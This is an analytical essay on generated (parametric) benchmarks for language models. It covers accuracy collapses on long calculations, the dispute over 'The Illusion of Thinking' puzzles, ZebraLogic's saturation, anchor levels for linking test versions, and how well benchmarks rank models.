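Working outwards from the innermost bracket gives 12, 15, 75, 77, 385, 391, 2,737 and 2,740, and requires remembering only one number at a time. The calculation is a chain of dependent steps with growing numbers, so two of the five shortlisted dimensions measure much the same thing.

The best evidence for separate causes is that Llama 3 8B failed early on operations per branch but did as well as the other models on parallel products. A model with the opposite pattern would make the case much stronger, but the study has none, because all seven models failed at about the same point on parallel products.

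A limit on answer length could also cause the same collapse in every model. Writing out a product and adding it to the total takes roughly 20 tokens, so a limit of 512 tokens would cut off answers at around 25 products. Nothing suggests that Patil and colleagues set such a limit, but the paper gives no maximum answer length and has no section on limitations.

Such a limit wouldn't explain the failures on five to twelve dependent steps, because a full solution to those questions is short. They look more like the failures of models that answer without writing out their work. When Sinha and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 and other large models to answer immediately, none could reliably add up more than six values. The written answers from the algebra study would show whether its models also skipped steps.

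Results from models that reason before answering are also evidence against a fixed limit. In Sinha and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without written reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. Training and room to reason evidently raised the limit considerably, and GPT-5 completed many more steps than R1.

The same contrast appears in tasks with dependent steps. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, had three reasoning models repeatedly multiply a number by one value and add another. The fitted curves imply 50% thresholds of about 50 steps for DeepSeek R1, 100 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 200 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All seven models in the algebra study were at zero by 12 steps. The tasks aren't equally hard, since Raju and Netrapalli kept every intermediate result between −9 and 9, but the difference in step counts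 is too large to support a general limit near 12.

Several comparisons could separate the possible causes of the collapse on parallel products.

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Longer text | Add irrelevant text to a sum of 10 products until it is as long as a sum of 30 |
| More operations | Compare 30 products with a plain sum of 60 digits, which also has 59 operations |
| Too many results to remember | Ask for a running total in one version and for all the products first in another |
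| Limited answer length | Double the limit and count unfinished answers |
| Training | Test versions of the same model with and without training for long reasoning |
| Architecture | Train models of different designs on the same data and compare their thresholds |

Malek and colleagues made a comparison like the first by adding sentences about unrelated people to word problems. The models sometimes overlooked essential statements among the irrelevant ones, so longer text can cause failures even when a problem requires no more steps. Architecture may still affect how far a model gets. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3-Next, which partly replaces the usual attention mechanism, outperformed some larger models that use only standard attention. But a failure common to seven models may come from their training or from the test conditions, which they also share.

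### Counting by multiplying

In the counting test, models compute sums such as 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7. Claude 3.5 Haiku solved every level up to 300 copies of the number, which Patil and colleagues attribute to the model multiplying the number by the count instead of adding. If so, its score measures a different ability from the other models' scores.

Multiplying still requires knowing that there are 300 copies, so this explanation leaves out how the model counted them. The count doesn't have to be exact at that level, because the scoring rule allows an error of 0.5% and a count of 299 makes the total only 0.33% too small.

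Guessing may have helped too, because the largest levels are all round numbers (60, 100, 150, 200 and 300). GPT-4o Mini's score rose back to 100% at 100 copies and then fell to zero again. The paper suggests that the model multiplies only occasionally, but a model that used "about 100" as the count for any long list would produce the same result. Testing levels such as 97 and 143 copies would help distinguish the two explanations.

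The team also ran a control test in which the same answers came from powers, with nothing to count. They say a model that passes the control but fails the original is "provably failing at counting". But the control also removes the long text and the many additions, so either could have caused the failure.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A better-known dispute about a collapse began in June 2025 with a study from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles, each with one number that sets its size:

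- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg. Only one disc may move at a time, and a larger disc may never lie on a smaller one.
- In checker jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding or jumping.
- In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
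- In blocks world, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The team made 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, eventually to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, it collapsed at about seven or eight discs. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below the token limit. Including the solution method in the prompt barely helped. The paper concludes that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, calls the result the latest of many cases where neural networks fail outside their training data.

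The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Lawsen credits to Claude Opus. It argued that the large Hanoi puzzles need answers longer than the limit, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles have no solution. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said the reply was a joke and full of errors. Malek and colleagues nevertheless consider some of its criticisms legitimate, and the two described here are easy to check.

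### The Tower of Hanoi, move by move

To move *n* discs, a player first moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, then moves the largest, then puts the others back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2^*n* − 1. Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per move. The last two columns of the table apply the formula *r*^*L* from the discussion of accuracy curves.

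| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0% | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | about 0% | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 0% | about 0% |

The list of moves for 13 discs no longer fits into 64,000 tokens, and Apple's team removed all sizes above 12 from the revised paper. But a solution for eight discs takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit doesn't explain the collapse at that size. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models stop because they predict that the answer will be too long. Dubach quotes a similar argument by Sean Goedecke in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*. In Goedecke's own tests, models decided early on that hundreds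 of steps were too many and looked for a way around them. If that is common, eight-disc and ten-disc puzzles test different things.

Some models may well give up, but that can't be the whole explanation, because many answers contain illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs, and within the first 100 moves with ten discs. In a BeyondBench example from Srivastava and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-4B made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disc puzzle. It continued with invalid moves up to step 63, where it declared the puzzle solved.

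The table also shows why plotting accuracy against the number of discs can make ordinary errors look like a sudden collapse. Each extra disc roughly squares the chance of success, so a model that gets 99% of moves right solves 73% of puzzles with five discs but 8% with eight. A constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs. It made its first error after more than 100 moves with ten discs, but before move 50 with 12.

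Raju and Netrapalli varied the number of moves while keeping the puzzle at ten discs. They asked only for the first *c* moves and gave the models a simple rule for choosing each one. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew. They conclude that small errors build up as a model processes more text, until one of them changes the output. Their formula fits the results well, but it has two adjustable parameters, and a variant with different assumptions fits about equally well. The fit is therefore weak evidence for their proposed mechanism.

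Both teams found that models fail even when the prompt contains the method. Shojaee and colleagues attribute this to a limitation in following logical steps, whereas Raju and Netrapalli attribute it to random slips in a procedure that requires no reasoning. They disagree partly about whether careful execution counts as reasoning. Either way, these models couldn't be relied on to write out hundreds of moves unaided.

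Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disc puzzle, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This shows that they could produce the method. However, Shojaee and colleagues point out that such programs are probably in the training data, so a correct program doesn't show that a model worked out the method itself.

### Puzzles without a solution

In their river-crossing puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for more. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for when a solution exists. A boat for *k* people can get at most 2*k* − 1 pairs across if *k* is two or three, and any number if *k* is four or more. Every puzzle with six or more pairs was therefore impossible, and the original study counted each as a failure.

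The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues argue that their conclusion still holds, because most models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes just 11 crossings. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-person boat, so not all reasoning models of the time failed at that size.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four, but these have a simple solution. One pair can take the others across one pair at a time, so no actor is ever without their agent. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings, all following the same pattern. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three were much harder for the model. The number of pairs is therefore a poor difficulty parameter unless the boat size is fixed, and with a fixed boat size the puzzle soon becomes either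 trivial or impossible.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoids the problem by using only the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size.

### What the reruns found

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested whether shorter answers would prevent the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. Over ten attempts at each number of discs, it still began to fail at around eight. Two copies of the model working together did worse. They had trouble from four discs onwards and often moved discs back and forth without finishing.

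Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, asked models for one move at a time, with the solution method in the prompt and no tools. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% for every move. That is still far too high to get thousands of moves right in a row, but asking for each move several times and taking the most common answer can correct occasional errors.

In checker jumping, by contrast, the model got most moves right almost every time but was wrong more than half the time in a few positions. Voting doesn't help in those positions, because the most common answer is wrong. As a result, GPT-5.2 solved 20% of puzzles with 13 checkers on each side, 100% with 14, none with 15 and 96% with 16. An evaluator who stopped at 13 would have reported a collapse in accuracy, even though the model solved every puzzle with 14.

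The difficult positions were mostly different for different models, so the difficulty doesn't come from the puzzle alone. When the model's answers disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had it predict eight moves ahead and combined several predictions. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 then solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers on each side, which take 323 moves. In Apple's study, models' accuracy had collapsed at about four checkers on each side, which takes 24 moves. The puzzle therefore doesn't impose a fixed limit on language models, but we can't say how much of the improvement came from the newer model and how much from the much greater help it received.

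The dispute also concerned whether models should be tested with tools. Lawrence Chan, quoted by The Decoder, asks why we should judge a language model without them when even ordinary chatbots can run code. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the problem. Testing with tools and testing without them are both reasonable, but someone who wants to use an agent with a code interpreter learns little from its score without one.

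### Reading a collapse

Before attributing a sudden drop to a particular weakness, an evaluator can check for the most common alternatives:

- Solve every question with a program first. An impossible question belongs in the test only if "no solution" counts as a correct answer.
- Work out how long a full answer is, leave room for reasoning, and report unfinished answers separately from wrong ones. Discarded answers matter too. Shojaee and colleagues removed some that didn't follow the required format, and they report a score of 18.2% for DeepSeek-R1 at eight discs, which is impossible with all 25 attempts.
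- State which tools the model had. If it will normally run code, test it with code as well.
- Read some answers from just before and just after the drop to see whether the method changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on long additions was erratic until Raju and Netrapalli prescribed a method, after which it fell smoothly.
- Use several seeds and test sizes beyond the apparent limit. The standard Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position for each number of discs, so 25 attempts are 25 tries at the same question. Raju and Netrapalli relabelled the discs at random, which gave them many versions of the same size and made memorised solutions useless.

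## How long generated tests stay informative, and what they miss

A parametric benchmark never has to saturate in theory, because a program can always write a longer sum or a bigger puzzle. But most teams publish their questions at a few set difficulty levels and other researchers keep using those levels, so the benchmark saturates much like a fixed one.

### ZebraLogic, from 81% to 97.5% in seven months

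*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, February 2025) tested language models on 1,000 logic grid puzzles, also called zebra puzzles. Each puzzle has *N* houses in a row and *M* attributes, such as the residents' names, drinks and hobbies. The model must work out which values belong to each house from clues like "the cook lives directly left of the milk drinker". The values of each attribute can be arranged in *N*! ways, so there are (*N*!)^*M* possible arrangements, from 4 in the smallest puzzles (2 × 2) to about 10¹⁷ in the largest (6 × 6).

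| Group | Puzzles | Possible arrangements | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 320 | Under 1,000 | 97.2% | 84.7% |
| Medium | 280 | Up to a million | 92.1% | 28.9% |
| Large | 200 | Up to 10 billion | 78.0% | 4.0% |
| X-Large | 200 | More than that | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| All | 1,000 | | 81.0% | 36.2% |

OpenAI's o1 performed best overall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best among models that don't reason at length before answering. Lin and colleagues called the decline a "curse of complexity" and suspected "inherent constraints" in the models, although they found that longer reasoning helped more than anything else they tried.

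By September 2025 most of the decline had disappeared. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Meituan, lists seven reasoning models with scores between 90.9% and 97.5%. The best, Qwen3-235B, missed about 25 puzzles, so it solved at least 87% of the X-Large group even if all its misses were there. Meituan's ordinary chat model reached 89.3%, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). The test still separated the best of the seven reasoning models from the worst, but the top two were only 1.4 points apart, which is less than two standard errors.

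Researchers went on using the same puzzles anyway. *ARBOR* (October 2026), a study of reasoning errors, uses the original 1,000. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, a different team, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), used the published method to generate 400 harder puzzles. These range from 7 × 5 to 8 × 10, and the largest have about 10⁴⁶ arrangements. Working unaided, four open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters solved between 0% and 1.25% of them. One of the four, gpt-oss-20b, reached the limit of about 30,000 tokens on every puzzle before answering. The team didn't test any leading models, so we don't know whether the harder puzzles would again distinguish between them.

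Test conditions can distort a comparison between levels. In the same paper, when gpt-oss-20b only had to translate the clues for an exact solver, it got 33.5% of the X-Large puzzles right and 94.2% of the next group up, even though the bigger puzzles were no easier. The most likely reason is that the limit was about 4,000 tokens per answer on the older X-Large puzzles and 30,000 on the new, bigger ones.

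Official leaderboards can also overstate how much room for improvement is left. In June 2026, the top score on ZebraLogic's leaderboard was 91.7%. Skaisgiris and colleagues present 97.9%, their best result with a solver, as a new record, but Qwen3-235B had scored 97.5% without a solver nine months earlier.

### Other suites at set levels

*NPHardEval* (2023) has nine tasks at ten levels of difficulty, and its questions were to be replaced every month. Replacing them helps against leaks but not against saturation, because the new questions come from the same ten levels. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism and proposes a suite that can keep growing. The suite generates 25 kinds of NP-complete problem. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving such problems, but a program can quickly check a proposed solution. Yang,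 Wang and colleagues raised the difficulty until the leading models of early 2025 scored below 10%.

Any generator with a working difficulty parameter can produce a test on which models score low, but a low score is no more useful than a high one. In the Rasch model, a question that a model answers correctly 5% of the time gives as much information as one it answers correctly 95% of the time. A generator is useful for comparing models only if some difficulty level in between separates them, and evaluators have to find that level again for each generation of models.

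NP-complete puzzles can be solvable for models that can run code. A small open model with a solver got 84.75% of the 400 hardest zebra puzzles right, which are NP-complete. Yang and colleagues chose NP-complete problems partly because they expected them to stay hard for such models. But NP-completeness describes how difficulty grows as problems get arbitrarily large, and a puzzle that fits into a prompt is often small enough for an ordinary solver.

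BeyondBench, by Srivastava and colleagues, separated some models poorly from the start. With tools, GPT-5 scored 71.8% on its hard problems, GPT-5 mini 69.4% and GPT-5 nano 69.9%. Tool use was hiding the differences between them, since without tools they scored 50.3%, 41.4% and 22.3%. (The paper's first abstract gives GPT-5's loss on the hard problems without tools as 16.81%, but that is its loss over all three suites. On the hard suite it lost 21.5 points.) The final abstract, from 2026, still reports on 2025 models, so it is unclear how well the benchmark separates current ones.

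BeyondBench also adjusts problem sizes to the length of answer a model can give. A model limited to 32,000 tokens gets Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to eight discs, while one with 128,000 could get ten. This avoids penalising a model for its token limit, but two scores on the "hard" suite can come from different problems.

### Longer, dearer and more of the same

A higher setting often adds only length. In the chain of steps from the discussion of accuracy curves, a model with 99% reliability per step reaches its 50% threshold at 69 steps, and one with 99.99% reliability reaches it at 6,931. Suppose each step takes 20 tokens, output costs $10 per million tokens, and the test has 400 questions at the threshold. Running it costs about $5.50 for the first model and $554 for the second. Writing the questions still costs almost nothing, but each tenfold cut in a model's error rate makes an informative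 test about ten times as expensive to run.

Models don't always use more tokens on harder problems. On ZebraLogic, o1-preview wrote about 400 reasoning tokens for each point at which a standard solver had to backtrack, but its output levelled off on puzzles with more than 30 such points. Yang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 wrote more as problems got harder, up to a point, and then wrote less. At the highest difficulty levels, a test may therefore partly measure the model's tendency to keep reasoning.

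Once a model has a method that works at any size, further levels test endurance. Someone who can solve a 6 × 6 zebra puzzle by systematic elimination can solve an 8 × 10 one the same way, but must complete more steps without a mistake. Endurance is worth measuring, especially in a model that will work unattended for hours. But a rising threshold on such a test is evidence that the model has become more reliable, and provides little evidence about whether it can now solve new kinds of problem.

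Some designers have added other controls. *CogniLoad* (2025) has separate settings for a puzzle's length, its intrinsic difficulty and the share of distracting statements. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) adds clues that are true but useless, and uses 2 × 3 puzzles for GPT-4o mini and 4 × 5 for o3-mini. These controls delay saturation but don't prevent it, because a model can also learn to ignore useless clues. Eventually somebody has to write a new generator, which takes the same kind of human ingenuity as writing a new fixed benchmark.

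### Anchor levels

If a benchmark covers levels 1–5 this year and levels 4–8 next year, a score of 60% won't mean the same thing in both years. Evaluators can solve this by keeping some levels, called anchors, in both versions (here levels 4 and 5) and running some of the same models on both.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, used both an older and a newer version to evaluate OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On the newer ARC-AGI-2, o4-mini scored under 3% at both low and medium effort, so the test couldn't distinguish the two settings. On the older ARC-AGI-1, it scored 21% at low effort and 41% at medium.

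Models that have taken both versions can also link the two. Under the Rasch formula, a change in average difficulty shifts every model's log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by roughly the same amount. Snorkel AI, a data company, lists results for two versions of Terminal-Bench, in which agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line. Claude Opus 5 scored 42.7% on version 3.0 and 53.9% on version 4.0, and Claude Fable 5 scored 34.1% and 44.5%.

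| Model | Log-odds, version 3.0 | Log-odds, version 4.0 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.29 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −0.66 | −0.22 | 0.44 |

Version 4.0 was therefore easier for these two models, at least under the conditions of each test. GPT-5.6 Sol's 34.6% on version 3.0 would correspond to about 45% on version 4.0. Comparing the unconverted score with GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% on version 4.0 would overstate the progress between the two models by about ten points. The close match between the shifts is partly luck, because version 4.0 has only 66 tasks and a single score is uncertain by about 12 points either way.

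A fixed benchmark has to reuse the same questions as anchors, so those questions are the most likely to leak. A generator has an advantage because it can keep the level and change the seeds, but the code, prompt and token limit must stay the same. The anchor level must also be informative for both generations of models, because a level on which every new model scores 99% hardly links the two scales.

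### What an exact answer key rules out

In a zebra puzzle, every clue is true and has only one meaning, and the clues together lead to exactly one solution. Lin and colleagues wanted these properties in order to separate logic from knowledge.

A manager might ask for a staff rota and add, "try to keep Anna off Fridays". The model has to decide whether this is a rule or a preference, what to do if nobody else can work that day, and whether to ask. It may also need to know the local law on rest breaks, which nobody mentioned. A designer who wants an exact answer key has to settle all of this before the program writes the question, so the model is left with a scheduling puzzle that doesn't test its judgement on these points.

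Yang and colleagues argue that NP-complete problems are relevant to practice because they include routing, packing and scheduling. This is true of the calculation at the core of such work, but a company can hand that calculation to a solver, so the model contributes mostly by finding out what the problem is.

The Artificial Analysis index includes tests of abilities that generated tests miss. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 knowledge questions and separately measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a finished office task if the model broke a safety rule while doing it. In AA-Briefcase, models produce files for 91 work tasks, and part of the score depends on the quality of the analysis and presentation. These tests are much closer to real work, but their makers have to write the tasks and decide what counts as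 good, and several of the tests need a language model as judge.

### Agreement with an index is not prediction

Makers of generated tests often defend the tests' relevance by pointing out that the scores agree with those on other benchmarks. Lin and colleagues say that ZebraLogic scores agree with those on two popular tests of mathematics and programming, and PetriBench's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the Artificial Analysis index across 28 model settings.

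But if two rankings of 28 models agree perfectly except that one has the top five in reverse order, their rank correlation is still

1 − 6 × 40 / (28 × 783) = 0.989,

where 40 is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Even with the top eight reversed it is 0.95. A buyer choosing among the best few models could thus pick the worst of them on the advice of a test with an excellent correlation.

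Meituan's table of seven strong models of similar age shows no sign that models with higher scores on ZebraLogic also score higher on SWE-bench, the test of fixing real software. Qwen3-235B came first on ZebraLogic and last on SWE-bench, with 34.4%. GPT-5 came fifth on ZebraLogic and first on SWE-bench, with 74.9%. The rank correlation between the two tests was −0.36. The correlation between SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written by experts, was 0.64. Neither correlation is statistically significant with seven models, and Meituan copied most of the SWE-bench scores from other reports, which may have used different setups.

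Training a model on one generator's zebra puzzles can make its score on that generator a poor guide even to its score on other zebra puzzles. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) reports 93.2% on new puzzles from the program that supplied its training data and 64.7% on ZebraLogic, which words its puzzles differently.

Better evidence would come from testing whether a generated benchmark predicts performance on real tasks. Researchers could record the benchmark scores of ten models of similar strength, then have people judge the models' work on such tasks without knowing which model produced it. The benchmark would help someone choose a model only if it predicted those results better than a general index does. It might pass this test for narrow predictions, such as that a model with a higher threshold on long calculations makes fewer mistakes in long spreadsheets.

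### The alternatives

The main alternatives differ in how long they last, what they cost, how realistic they are and how well they resist leaks.

| Kind of test | Time until the best models bunch | Cost | Realism | Resistance to leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated puzzles | Months at set levels, longer if someone raises them | Low to write, rising to run | Low | Good against leaked questions, poor against training on the generator |
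| Expert-written questions | Often one or two years | High for each question | Real knowledge in an exam format | Poor once public |
| Refreshed sets | Depends on how hard the new material is | Steady human work | Depends on the source | Good for questions newer than the model |
| Hand-made interactive tasks | Possibly under a year | High for each environment | Varies | Good while the tasks are private |
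| Rotating index | No fixed limit, but versions differ | Highest | Can be high | Depends on the parts |

Experts can write questions that no program could, but even very hard ones don't stay hard for long. The research group Epoch AI's page *GPT-5* lists the model's score as 22% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score has since reached 100%, less than a year and a half after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. In Akhtar and colleagues' study of 60 benchmarks, expert-written sets looked more durable than others of similar age, but at the current pace that may mean only a few extra months.

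In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that replacing such questions will cost more and more, because fewer people can write questions hard enough to separate the best AI systems as those systems improve. This is plausible, but they assume the accelerating cost in their economic model rather than derive it. They also argue that private companies will invest too little in good tests, because most of the benefit goes to others. This argument applies to generators too, and may help explain why nobody raised ZebraLogic's levels for so long.

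Refreshed sets such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench need a steady supply of recent questions. In Meituan's table, the seven models' scores spanned 19.5 points on LiveCodeBench and 6.6 on ZebraLogic. But the LiveCodeBench questions dated from August 2024 to May 2025, and some were probably old enough to have been in the models' training data. New questions are also not necessarily harder. LiveBench's top scores were close together despite its updates, and Artificial Analysis now lists LiveCodeBench as a legacy test.

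A rotating index replaces tests as they stop being informative. The current version of Artificial Analysis' index combines nine tests, and its legacy list has fourteen, including MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and earlier versions of tests it still uses. Replacing tests keeps the index informative, but scores on versions 4 and 5 can't be compared unless the same models have taken both. The newest tests are also small. One of them, a set of unpublished physics problems called CritPt, contributes 40 questions and a tenth of the total score.

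Test makers have little time to get a replacement right. No model since GPT-4 has led Epoch AI's capabilities index for much more than three months, the organization reports. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that model developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for making meaningful tests at the frontier.

### ARC-AGI-3

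Hand-made interactive tasks looked like the best way to keep benchmarks from saturating. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small game-like environments without instructions, where it must work out by trial and error what the controls do and what the goal is. This gives the model almost no known template to follow. When the ARC Prize Foundation presented the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored under 1%.

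Eight months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, from the same month, quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

ARC-AGI-3 went from being too hard to separate the models to being nearly solved in less time than many teams need to build a benchmark. Changing the setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 points, over three times the gap between it and Claude Fable 5.2. The standard setup still distinguishes the two models, but their order could depend on the software around each one.

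This comparison doesn't show that generated tests last longer, because ZebraLogic's best score was already 81% at launch, leaving much less room for improvement. It does suggest that novelty and human design don't protect a test from saturation for long either. Extending ARC-AGI-3 requires inventing new environments, whereas anyone with ZebraLogic's method can generate a larger puzzle in seconds, even if it only tests the same skill.

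### Hardt's case for rankings

In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress despite their flaws.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* argues that benchmarks are much better at ranking models than at measuring their abilities. The standard example is ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. In 2012 a neural network beat all its competitors on ImageNet, which started the boom in deep learning. When researchers rebuilt the test set from scratch in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order.

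On this view, ZebraLogic results can be evidence that one model solves such puzzles better than another, but not that a model has 97.5% of the logical ability it needs or that models have hit an inherent limit.

Even rankings are less reliable for language models, because each developer chooses its own training data. ImageNet's competitors all trained on the same pictures, but one language model may have trained on millions of examples of a task and another on none. Hardt and his colleagues therefore propose training every model on the same examples of a task before testing the models on it. In their experiments, rankings from different benchmarks then agreed much better.

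Parametric benchmarks are well suited to training every model on the same kind of problems before testing it, since the generator can supply as many practice problems as needed and new seeds for the test. Training on the generator is then no longer a hidden advantage, because every model gets it. The method requires access to the models' weights or a training service, which companies don't offer for all their leading models. It also ranks models by how well they do after this training, so a customer who will use a model as delivered still needs its score without it.
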